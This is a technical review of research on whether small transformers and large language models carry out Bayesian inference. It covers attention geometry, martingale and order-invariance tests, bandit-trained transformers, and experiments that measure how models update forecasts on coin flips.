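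Relabelling the symbols does no harm if the pattern involves no arithmetic. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* also tests rules that swap symbols in pairs, so that if A leads to B, then B leads to A. To recognise such a rule, a network only has to find where the current input appeared earlier as an output, and check whether it now leads back to its partner. Attention is well suited to finding a matching symbol. With new labels in every sequence, the transformer distinguished these swaps from arbitrary matchings with an entropy error of 0.009 bits.

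The network also learned to tell swaps from three-step cycles, in which A leads to B, B to C and C back to A. Neither kind of rule is a special case of the other, so the network could not succeed just by preferring the narrower kind until something contradicted it. Its entropy error was 0.076 bits, and its implied probability of a swap was off by only 0.001. But that probability is easy to get right for most of the sequence, since one returning symbol shows which kind of rule applies. The comparisons with arbitrary matchings are a better test of weighing evidence, because the best forecast there passes through intermediate probabilities.

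The transformer failed to learn some patterns even with fixed tokens. It learned rules that multiply every number by the same amount (error 0.03 bits), but not rules that multiply and then add (1.11 bits). A network of 25 million weights failed in the same way in all eight training runs. The researchers did not try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning on rotations, so it is still unclear whether a better method would succeed.

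These results are enough to answer the exclusion objection for model selection, but they do not show how the network arrives at its forecasts. For rotations, the optimal probability depends only on whether all pairs fit one rotation and on how many pairs there are, so a network could check the fit and use a confidence level learned for each number of pairs. The researchers reply to a similar objection about swaps that Bayesian model selection amounts to counting the remaining possibilities. That is a fair description of the calculation, but a network that learned the confidence levels from frequencies in training would not need to count the possibilities.

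The researchers also gave the swap task to five commercial language models in plain text. GPT-4o, the most accurate according to the paper, had an entropy error of 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small transformer. The researchers say this gap shows which model did better, but not by exactly how much. They had only the five most probable next tokens for some models and 20 samples per question for others, and the small transformer had trained on exactly this task. They also told the language models only that the rule was one-to-one, not that half of the rules were swaps. A reasoner who considered every one-to-one rule equally likely would have been right to ignore the swap pattern at first, so some of the gap comes from a different prior.

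### Geometry inside the small transformers

Attention uses three lists of numbers for each position in the input, called a query, a key and a value. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more weight the first position gives to the other's value. Agarwal and colleagues report a characteristic arrangement of all three in their trained transformers.

In the first layer, the keys for different symbols are nearly perpendicular, which would let the network treat each symbol as a separate hypothesis. In the bijection network, queries match the keys of the remaining possibilities more closely as the layers get deeper. Late in training, attention outputs lie along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the best forecast. The researchers interpret these findings as three stages: the network lays out the hypotheses, eliminates some, and then refines its confidence.

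The evidence for perpendicular keys is weak. The average cosine between keys (0 means perpendicular) was 0.052 in the bijection network and 0.061 in the hidden Markov network, compared with a reported value of about 0.08 for random vectors. But the standard formula for random directions gives about 0.058 in the first network's 192 dimensions and 0.050 in the second's 256. By that measure, the bijection network's keys are only slightly closer to perpendicular than random vectors, and the hidden Markov network's are further from it.

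The curve is more striking, but it may show only that the network keeps a count. In the bijection task, the entropy for a new input depends only on how many outputs remain, and a network that applied the exclusion rule would need that number too. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, which shows that the network uses all its layers, but not that each carries out a step of Bayesian elimination.

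In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) suggest how training might produce this arrangement. For each earlier position, let b be the rate at which the loss rises as attention to that position increases. The gradient of the loss with respect to the position's attention score is its current attention weight times b minus the attention-weighted average of b, or weight × (b − average). Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5, and b is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. The average is 0, so the gradients are −0.5 and +0.5. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so attention shifts towards the first position.

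The values change at the same time, each moving to reduce the errors of the positions that attend to it, in proportion to their attention weights. A useful value thus attracts more attention, which makes it more useful to the same positions. According to Agarwal and colleagues, attention often settles early while the values continue to improve. They compare this to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to groups and re-estimating the groups, but stress that this is only an analogy. It is a conjecture that Mamba should show similar dynamics and LSTMs should not.

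The equations hold for this kind of attention layer whatever data it trains on. They can explain why the parts of a network specialise, but not why its forecasts are Bayesian. The explanation for that has to come from the training data, as in the earlier proof about mixtures.

### The search in large models

Ordinary text has no known posterior to compare a model's predictions with. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) therefore looked for the same geometry in open language models, including versions of Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. They conclude that the static parts of this geometry (the perpendicular keys and the ordering by entropy) persist across these architectures.

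Their measurements are more mixed. In most layers, the average cosine between key components was between 0.034 and 0.18. This is well below the 0.35 to 0.45 found before training, but mostly no lower than the 0.02 to 0.04 they calculate for random directions. They also expected the values to collapse towards a single line when all prompts came from one subject. With mathematics prompts, the share of variance in the top two directions rose from 51% to 74% in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 61% to 64% in Phi-2. In Pythia-410M, that share was already above 99% with mixed prompts, although another part of the paper gives a much lower figure for this model.

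To test whether models use this geometry, the researchers gave them prompts with up to eight words labelled positive or negative, followed by a word to label. They computed a posterior for the rate of positive labels from a flat Beta prior, allowing for some wrong labels. In four of the five models, the position of the internal state along its main direction had a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80 with the entropy from this calculation. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, the correlation was only 0.03.

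One of the controls casts doubt on whether these models were tracking the posterior. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the words, the internal states no longer moved steadily as examples were added. They treat this as a success, because shuffled labels carry no information about the words. But their formula for the posterior uses only the number of labels of each kind, which shuffling does not change. The shuffle would not have affected a model that tracked that posterior, so these models were probably responding to whether the labels suited the words.

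The researchers also intervened on the geometry, though only in Pythia-410M, by removing the direction associated with entropy from the values in five layers at once. The correlation between position along that direction and the entropy of the model's forecast fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the match between the forecasts and the calculated posterior changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions slightly improved the match. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction is a "representational trace" of the inference, not the part of the network that performs it. The model may spread the relevant information over many directions, in which case finding it would require a larger intervention.

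## Can an agent score like the optimum without reasoning as a Bayesian?

For coins whose rates of heads are drawn from a flat prior, a one-line program that applies Laplace's rule, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), makes the same forecasts as a reasoner who updates a full posterior after every flip. The program contains no explicit probability distribution over the coin's possible rates, but its log loss is exactly optimal, so no measure of performance can distinguish the two.

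### A rule or an inference?

On one view, this program does all there is to Bayesian inference in the coin task, because the posterior can be recovered from its forecasts. After heads, tails, heads, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to another head and, if that head arrives, 4/6 to the next one. It therefore assigns two more heads in a row a probability of 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.4. For a Bayesian, this is the posterior average of θ², and subtracting 0.6² gives the posterior variance, 0.04. The probabilities of longer runs of heads give the averages of higher powers of θ, and together these averages determine the whole posterior.

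Bruno de Finetti proved a general version of this in 1929. If a forecaster's probability for a sequence of flips never depends on their order, however long the sequence, then its forecasts are exactly those of a Bayesian with some prior over the rate of heads. Falck and colleagues rely on this theorem when they treat learning from independent examples as Bayesian if and only if the order of the examples makes no difference.

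On the opposing view, the programmer did the inference, and the program only applies the result. Suppose a witness reports that at least two of three flips landed heads, but not how many. Under a flat prior, two heads and three heads are equally likely, so the best forecast is the average of 3/5 and 4/5, or 0.7. Someone who understands the problem can work this out, but the program can't because it accepts only exact counts. It also cannot use the information that the coin came from a bag of tails-heavy coins, or that somebody swapped the coin after the second flip.

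The two views make the same predictions about any test that keeps the prior and the type of evidence fixed. A test on longer sequences can expose a memorised table, but the program works at any length. Evidence that a network uses the counts doesn't separate the two views either, because the program also uses them. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Qwen2.5-7B uses the counts. They took pairs of prompts with different counts and copied a small part of the model's internal state from one prompt to the other. This restored 85–88% of the difference in the model's preference between the two possible next symbols, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

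An experimenter can separate the views only by changing the premises at test time, for example by stating a new prior or a new way that the hidden facts produce the data. The hidden Markov task of Agarwal and colleagues partly does this, because each sequence begins with new probabilities that the network must use. A transformer's success on that task is better evidence of a general procedure than any score on coins from a single prior. The difference may only be one of degree, since a general procedure is also a rule that accepts more kinds of input.

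### Two tests of coherence

Sufficient-statistic invariance and the martingale property are weaker requirements, and an experimenter can check both from an agent's outputs alone.

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for every ordering of the same flips because, for any given probability of heads, the probability of a sequence depends only on its counts of heads and tails. In a bandit with yes/no rewards, the same argument applies to the counts of successes and failures on each arm.

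The martingale property follows from averaging over what might happen next. Let a and b be the counts of heads and tails, including the prior's imaginary observations. The current forecast is a/(a + b). It becomes (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) after a head and a/(a + b + 1) after a tail, so its expected value after one more flip is

[a/(a + b)] × [(a + 1)/(a + b + 1)] + [b/(a + b)] × [a/(a + b + 1)] = a/(a + b)

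The weights must be the agent's own probabilities. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time, a Bayesian who started with a flat prior will usually raise its forecast of heads, which is consistent with Bayesian reasoning.

The table applies both tests to four simple forecasters.

| Forecaster | After heads, tails, heads | After tails, heads, heads | Expected next forecast after heads, tails, heads |
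| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Starts at 0.5, moves a quarter of the way to each result | 0.602 | 0.648 | 0.602 |
| Adds 0.1 to the optimal forecast | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.717 |
| Share of heads so far | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The forecaster that moves a quarter of the way has the martingale property but fails invariance, because it gives recent flips more weight. A forecaster that adds 0.1 to the optimal forecast satisfies invariance but lacks the martingale property. If it generates flips from its own forecasts, it produces too many heads, which then push its forecasts higher still.

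The share of heads passes both tests, but it is a very poor forecast early on. After one head, it gives tails a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite if tails comes next.

### The martingale test on language models

Falck and colleagues introduced the martingale test for language models in 2024. In their example, a drug company is halfway through a trial of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate results for the other 50. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model's prediction for patient 51 should be the same, on average, whether or not it first generates results for the others. If the average prediction changes, the model is treating its own output as new evidence.

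In their coin task, the prompt stated that the flips were independent with a fixed unknown probability of heads, then listed 20, 50 or 100 results. The model generated 200 continuations, either half as long as the list or twice as long. The researchers compared the average result in the first half of the continuations with that in the second half. A Bayesian expects no difference, because every future flip has the same probability of heads given the flips already seen. They also examined how flips related to later ones. To allow for chance, they ran a Bayesian with a flat prior through the same procedure and recorded the range of its results.

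Most models stayed within the Bayesian's range on short continuations, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them fell outside it on long ones. Llama 2 and Mistral, tested on continuations ten times as long as the list, drifted steadily towards 1, much like the forecaster that adds 0.1.

Models did worse with other kinds of data. On draws from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, where the models were told only the variance, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's own draws had a variance of 0.71, which is impossible for a Bayesian who accepts the stated variance, since uncertainty about the mean can only increase the variance of the draws. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that listed fever and a diagnosis. Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model on similar data brought it closer to the martingale property, but it still failed some checks.

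Long continuations are a harsh test of an approximate reasoner. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small chance of a lapse at each step will probably lapse somewhere in a long continuation. With a 1% chance per flip, 63% of 100-flip continuations would contain at least one lapse. They removed outlying continuations for this reason, and also calculated how large a violation could be and still be harmless.

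They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. That is fair if the hypothesis means exact inference on arbitrary data. But in the coin experiments, several models' short continuations looked just like a Bayesian's, so those results suggest an approximation that breaks down as a model conditions on more of its own output. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

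### What incoherence costs

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exact Bayesians, but argue that departures from Bayesian inference matter only as far as they increase log loss. A forecaster receives its data in one order, and its log loss counts only the forecasts it makes as the data arrive.

Suppose the best forecast is 0.6, and a network gives 0.55 after half of the possible orderings and 0.65 after the other half. The network fails the invariance test, but its excess log loss averages only 0.0076 bits. Its average forecast is right, so all of this loss comes from its sensitivity to order. Chlon and colleagues prove that excess loss always splits into the excess loss of the order-averaged forecast and the additional loss from relying on a single ordering.

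In small transformers trained on coin flips, the measured excess loss was about 0.002 bits per flip averaged over orderings, and between 0.005 and 0.010 bits per flip for the worst ordering sampled. Networks given no information about position made the same forecast for every ordering.

Making a model more coherent can also make its forecasts worse. When Chlon and colleagues reset the position signals in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example appeared to be in the same place, the variance of its forecasts across orderings fell by a factor of about 21, but its log loss rose by about 3%. They made this change after training, so the increase may reflect inputs the model had not learned to handle.

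### The coherence tests on bandit networks

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues applied both tests to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best arm from a record of pulls and rewards. They call a network a posterior sampler if its arm probabilities could come from updating some prior by Bayes' rule, drawing payout rates from the result, and choosing an arm from those rates by a fixed rule. In Thompson sampling, that rule is to choose the best arm. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a network could satisfy it without storing a posterior.

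DPT does not predict rewards, so it cannot generate the continuations that the martingale test needs. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next arm and reward in records of a Thompson sampling agent.

They trained small four-layer transformers on three kinds of bandit. Two had five arms and 500 pulls, one with yes/no rewards and the other with normally distributed rewards. The third was a linear bandit with ten arms and 200 pulls, in which two hidden numbers determine the expected reward of every arm, so each pull is evidence about all of them.

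Each invariance test used records from 5,000 new bandits and altered each record without changing its sufficient statistic. One alteration sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest. The other replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same total, so rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 might become 0.9, −0.1 and 0.7. Tests with yes/no rewards used only sorting. Each test then checked whether the average change in the arm probabilities was zero. Random shuffling would not have worked for records of random pulls, because changes in opposite directions would cancel even in a network that was sensitive to order.

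Each martingale test started from one fixed record, from which the network generated 5,000 continuations. The test compared the network's arm probabilities before and after these continuations. The table counts the tests that rejected coherence at the 5% level.

| Network | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPT | 56 of 56 | not possible |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

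The largest p-value in any invariance test was about 0.0002, and many were below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The two exceptions in the martingale tests, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, both came from GDPT on yes/no bandits, starting from records it had collected itself. Five other tests in that group had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which would not remain significant after a standard correction for running so many tests.

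On bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, although it failed every coherence test there.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the transformer's sensitivity to order is not the main source of the violations. A transformer with no position signals can treat its examples as an unordered set, and *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) reports that such a network's predictions were nearly identical to those of an exact Bayesian method. Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ this way and retested them on normal-reward bandits. Sorting now made no difference, as the design guarantees, but both networks failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ failed every martingale test.

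### How much the rejections prove

A tiny p-value means that the average change is almost certainly not zero, but the change can still be small. With 5,000 records and five arms, an average change of about 0.3 standard deviations is enough for a p-value near 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the changes have a standard deviation of one percentage point across records, that is an average change of about 0.3 percentage points.

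Total variation distance would directly measure the size of the incoherence. Chen and colleagues plot this distance only between each network and Thompson sampling, and it stays above zero even when the rewards are similar. That gap could also come from a different prior, which their definition of a posterior sampler allows. They do not report the distance between a network's responses to a record and to its altered version, so the size of the incoherence is unknown.

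The altered records also differ greatly from the training data. In a yes/no record with 25 successes in 50 pulls, sorting puts every failure before every success, which would happen by chance in about one of every 10¹⁴ random orderings. The replaced rewards have a variance of about 1/3, while the true rewards on an arm have a variance of 0.09. An exact Bayesian who knew the true variance would ignore the extra scatter, but a network has not been trained on it.

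The theorem in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that equates DPT with posterior sampling assumes an exact fit on every record. The paper justifies this assumption with a weaker claim, that the average error over training records approaches zero with unlimited data. A network could have an average error near zero and still respond badly to records that almost never occur. The invariance tests thus refute the exact claim but provide little evidence about how the networks handle ordinary records. To test that, an experimenter could shuffle ordinary records and average the total variation distance between a network's responses before and after shuffling, which is never negative, so differences would not cancel.

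The martingale tests have a more serious problem, because they are valid only if the continuations are draws from the network's own posterior predictive. Chen and colleagues say that both variants generate such draws, but the training target of DPT′ suggests that DPT′ does not. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm's reward, then uses that prediction for whichever arm it pulls.

Even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail for this reason. If two arms have flat priors and arm 1 has succeeded once, the probability that arm 1 is better is 2/3, and the better arm's expected success probability is 3/4. The correct success probabilities for the next pull are 2/3 on arm 1 and 1/2 on arm 2, but DPT′ would use 3/4 for both. The table gives the probability that arm 1 is better after each possible result.

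| Next pull | After success | After failure | Average, correct predictions | Average, DPT′'s predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.688 |
| Arm 2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.667 | 0.583 |

DPT′ would pull arm 1 two thirds of the time, so its average would fall from 0.667 to 0.653. With 5,000 continuations, a test could easily detect this drop, even though the network's beliefs about the arms are exactly right.

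GDPT has a better target, since it learns the reward of the arm actually pulled. But it appears to predict the arm and the reward from the same internal state, in which case it draws the reward without conditioning on the arm it has just drawn. Both variants also draw rewards from a normal distribution, even for yes/no bandits, so their continuations can contain rewards such as 0.4 that never occur in training. The martingale failures may therefore reflect how the networks generate rewards rather than how they update. The invariance results don't depend on generated data, so they are the stronger evidence.

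### Optimal players fail the martingale test too

The martingale property holds for forecasts and for the choices of a posterior sampler, but generally not for the choices of a Bayes-optimal player. In the two-pull game with a known 55% arm and an untried arm, the optimal player pulls the untried arm first and pulls it again only after a success. Its probability of choosing that arm therefore falls from 1 to an average of 0.5. Thompson sampling chooses the untried arm with probability 0.45 at first, then 0.6975 after a success or 0.2025 after a failure, so the average stays at 0.45.

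The optimal player's beliefs are coherent. Its expected payout for the untried arm is 0.5 before the pull and either 2/3 or 1/3 afterwards, which average 0.5. Its choices fail the test because they also depend on how many pulls remain and what each pull could reveal. Even on the last pull, a small change in belief can switch the player's choice from one arm to the other, because it chooses the arm with the higher expected payout.

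A network can depart from posterior sampling and earn more reward. In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict optimal actions. In games of up to about 50 pulls, the transformers explored less than standard methods such as Thompson sampling and had much lower regret. Such a network could do worse than Thompson sampling on a test of whether its choices have the martingale property, even though it earns more reward.

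Invariance is a fairer test of a reward-maximising player, provided that both records leave the same number of pulls. The optimal choice then depends only on the counts, unless two arms tie for best, in which case either choice is optimal. To apply the martingale test, an experimenter would need the player's forecast of each arm's reward instead of its choice of arm. The predictive agents of Kuo and colleagues, which learn to forecast their next reward, would be natural candidates.

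## Do large language models update like a Bayesian on coin flips?

Large language models usually shift their forecasts in the right direction as they read more coin flips, but often by the wrong amount. The size of the error depends heavily on the prompt. Models that first write down the counts of heads and tails come much closer to the Bayesian answer.

Experimenters chose the prior for the coins that the networks in earlier sections learned from, but nobody chose the prior of a commercial language model, so no single forecast is correct for it. The prompt's wording adds to the uncertainty because it brings in whatever the model has learned about how people write about coins. Unknown priors also complicated the earlier comparison in which commercial models did worse than a small transformer at recognising swap rules.

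### Reading a forecast from a language model

If researchers can see a model's token probabilities (a token is a word or part of a word), they can use the probability of "heads" as the next word as the model's forecast. The model also gives some probability to other words, so researchers rescale the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to sum to 1. If "heads" has 0.3 and "tails" has 0.2, the rescaled forecast for heads is 0.6.

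The experimenter can also prompt the model for the probability of heads as a number, or prompt it for a single flip many times and count the answers. With 100 answers from a model that outputs heads 60% of the time, the measured share of heads has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That share also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1 the answers follow the token probabilities, but if the token probability of heads is 0.6, the model outputs heads 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and every time at 0.

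These readings can disagree even for a perfect Bayesian. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and wants to predict the next flip correctly should say "heads" every time. An experimenter who counted those answers would conclude that this person was certain of heads.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured language models' forecasts in two ways, using the same records of 64 flips. They recorded the token probability a model gave to heads as the next outcome, and they asked it how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. The table shows how strongly each forecast follows the share of heads in the record. When that share rises from 25% to 75%, the forecast of a Bayesian with a flat prior rises from 17/66 to 49/66, a slope of 0.97.

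| Forecaster | Slope, token probability | Slope, stated number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Llama's token probabilities track the flips reasonably well, though they change too little, and its stated numbers barely change. Qwen3.8's token probabilities change too much, but its stated numbers have exactly the right slope. The wording of the question also matters. The slopes of the three smallest models rose from 0.02–0.32 to 0.43–0.66 when the researchers instead asked for the chance of heads on the next toss. A Bayesian would give the same number in answer to both questions.

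Longer samples can also mislead because the model may copy earlier flips instead of forecasting new ones. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write sixteen outcomes of the coin, it copied the first sixteen flips of the record in 217 of 240 attempts. The copied flips have roughly the right share of heads without any forecasting, which could be a problem for methods that rely on flips the model generates, such as the martingale test.

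### Priors and discounting

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) read token probabilities from small open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and OLMoE. To estimate each model's prior, they gave it 50 unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and recorded the probability of heads. Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) generally gave heads a probability of 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different rate. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated rate somewhat better, mainly for coins that always land the same way.

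These figures may partly reflect writing habits, since "heads" could be the more common word in such sentences. They also give only the prior's mean, not its strength. Beta(7,3) and Beta(70,30) both give heads a probability of 0.7 before any flips, but after ten tails in a row that probability drops to 0.35 under the first prior and only to 0.64 under the second.

When Gupta and colleagues added flips to the prompt, the models' forecasts moved towards the coin's true rate. Three flips helped considerably, but a gap remained after 100 flips. Model size made little difference within Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

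They then tested how the models respond to change, using sequences of 100 flips in which the rate of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. Ordinary Beta updating reacted too slowly to match the models, so the researchers added a discount, γ. Each new flip first shrinks both of the Beta distribution's counts and then adds 1 to one of them:

a ← γa + 1 after heads, or γa after tails

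b ← γb after heads, or γb + 1 after tails

With γ = 1, this is the usual Bayesian update. If γ is less than 1, the total weight of all the flips never exceeds that of 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted flips. The last column of the table gives this limit for each fitted γ.

| Model | Fitted γ | Most evidence it can hold, in flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
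| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most of their errors come from poor priors. They base this on the models' forecasts, which start out biased towards heads and then follow the general shape of a Bayesian's forecasts as flips accumulate.

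The fitted discounts are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. With Llama-3.1-8B's discount, the prior's imaginary observations keep only 8% of their original weight after 20 flips, so the prior cannot explain an error that remains after 100. The discount itself can explain such an error. On a coin with a fixed 75% rate of heads, a forecaster with this discount would typically still be off by about 11 percentage points after 100 flips, compared with 4 for one that counts every flip equally. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's discount gives the latest flip 69% of the weight.

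Discounting old flips may be reasonable in this experiment, however, because the rate of heads changed halfway through and a list of flips does not imply a fixed rate. A Bayesian who allowed for changes would also have given old flips less weight. The forecasts follow the recent share of heads, but the experiment cannot distinguish faulty updating from reasonably allowing for a change in the rate.

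The total attention weight that a model placed on either stretch of flips was almost uncorrelated with the quality of its forecast (correlations of 0.02 and −0.03).

### A prior that the method creates

Another way to estimate a model's prior is to ask it a chain of questions. The experimenter tells the model that 5 of 10 flips landed heads and asks how many heads to expect in 100. If the answer is 60, a computer simulates ten flips of a 60% coin, and the experimenter repeats the question with the new number of heads. If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, the answers in a long chain will be distributed like its prior. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths used this method in 2024 and found a prior over the probability of heads with peaks at 0 and 1, which means the model favored coins that nearly always land on the same side.

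Cui and Yu (2025) show in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that the procedure alone can produce the same peaks, even if the model has no such expectation. Suppose the model always scales up the share of heads it sees, so that 5 of 10 becomes 50 of 100 and 7 of 10 becomes 70. The simulated totals change at random until one of them is 0 or 10, and the chain then stays there. After ten heads, for example, the model predicts 100 heads and the computer simulates ten more. On average, each total equals the previous one, so a chain that starts at 7 heads ends at 10 in 70% of cases and at 0 in the other 30%.

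Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting total, which should make no difference in the long run if the answers are draws from a posterior. The starting total made a large difference for GPT-4o-mini, close to what the scaling rule predicts. GPT-4o's chains always ended near 100% heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could not get stuck there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku produced a hump centred on one half from every starting total. Llama-3.1-70B's answers leaned towards tails.

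Cui and Yu acknowledge that a model might pass this test even if it always gives the same answer to the same question. For example, a model with a flat prior might always state its posterior mean, (heads + 1)/12. Its chain stops depending on the starting total and settles into a hump around one half with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the flat prior has no hump and a standard deviation of 0.29. The humps from the two Claude models might likewise not be their priors. An experimenter could check by asking the same question repeatedly and seeing how much the answers vary.

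### Larger models and more extreme forecasts

Gupta and colleagues found that model size had little effect, but Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect in *BayesBench*. They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and compared the model's forecasts with those of a Bayesian with a flat prior. In the prompt, they gave the running totals and asked the model to predict the next flip by answering A for heads or B for tails. They read the token probabilities of the two letters, then swapped the letters' meanings and averaged the results, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

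Larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' forecasts often moved towards 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast was still moderate.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama's forecasts differed from the Bayesian forecast by an average of 24.9, 12.1 and 6.6 percentage points on the three coins, or 14.5 overall. Always predicting one half would give an average error of about 17 points on these coins, only slightly worse than the model's.

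The number of flips per message also affected the error, especially for small models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen had an average error of 26.4 points when each message contained one flip, 15.3 when each contained ten, and 18.2 when a single message contained all 100. With one flip per message, it did much worse than if it had always answered one half, even though the prompt always included the exact counts.

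The prompt asked which side would come up and allowed only a one-letter answer. To be right as often as possible, a model should put nearly all its probability on the likelier side, even if it estimates the rate of heads correctly. Samanta and colleagues interpret the larger models' extreme forecasts as overconfidence, but those models may simply have been better at answering the question. Asking for a percentage would separate the two explanations.

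The same doubt applies to BayesBench's film task, in which a model reads a viewer's ratings, infers which of four types the viewer is, and predicts the rating of another film. The total variation distance from the Bayesian answer on viewer type fell from 0.61 for the smallest Llama to 0.45 for the largest, but the distance on the predicted rating rose from 0.28 to 0.53. Here too the model answered with one letter. The comparison also favored the Bayesian calculation, which used the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages.

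Two other tasks have no exact posterior, so they can show that a model's answer is wrong but not how far the model departs from Bayesian updating. In medical triage, the models got 54–95% of "urgent" cases wrong, often by calling them emergencies, and the larger models tended to downgrade "observation" cases to "routine". The one-letter format cannot explain these errors, because the answer the models favoured was wrong. Models judging social conflicts were more lenient towards a person when talking with a simulation of that person than when only reading the same facts.

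### How many flips a forecast is worth

Li and colleagues found a way to test updating without knowing the prior. They measured how far new flips move a forecast, which shows how much evidence the forecast was already based on.

Suppose a model sees n flips and then m more. For a Bayesian with a Beta(a, b) prior, the forecast depends on the share of heads in the old flips with a slope of n/(a + b + n + m), and on the share in the new flips with a slope of m/(a + b + n + m). The ratio of the first slope to the second is n/m, whatever the values of a and b. Multiplying this ratio by m gives the number of new flips that the old flips are worth, which for such a Bayesian is always n, so 64 old flips are worth 64 new ones.

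For language models, they rarely were. The researchers presented the 64 flips either as a list or as counts of heads and tails, added 16 new flips, and asked for a number without letting the model reason first. The table shows how much weight five of the larger models gave the 64 old flips.

| Model | List, chance of heads next | Counts, chance of heads next | List, heads in next 100 | Counts, heads in next 100 |
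| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

Every list was worth less than 64, so the models gave the new flips too much weight, as in the discounting that Gupta and colleagues found. An assumption that the coin might change could explain this, but not the counts worth 128 or 151. It also doesn't readily explain why two questions with the same Bayesian answer give such different results. If the coin is fixed, a poor prior can't explain any of these figures, so much of the models' error must come from how they update.

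The gap did not shrink with model size. Of the nine open models in the study, the six with 8 to 32 billion parameters misweighted the old flips by an average factor of 2.1, and the three with more than 100 billion by a factor of 2.5.

Prompt layout had an effect that no prior over coins would predict. When the sixteen new flips continued the same line of text, they did not change Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities. When they started a new line, a record of 64 flips had the weight of 17. A discount of about 0.96 per flip would produce that figure, and it implies a much longer memory than the 0.47 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to the instruction-tuned version. The discount therefore seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model.

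Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no count of the evidence and instead re-estimate the rate from the text each time they answer. In one test, they copied Llama's internal state at the end of a 64-flip record into a record of eight flips. Llama did not then treat the short record as if it held as much evidence as the long one. Chlon and colleagues, by contrast, found that copying a small part of Qwen2.5-7B's state between prompts carried over most of the effect of the counts. The two results are compatible if a model computes the share of heads as it reads but does not store how many flips that share is based on. This explanation remains a guess because the experiments used different models and different parts of the network.

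### With reasoning and with code

Written reasoning removed most of these errors. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 flips then had the weight of 58 to 67 flips in their answers, whether the prompt gave them as a list or as counts. When a model miscounted, it based its answer on the wrong count.

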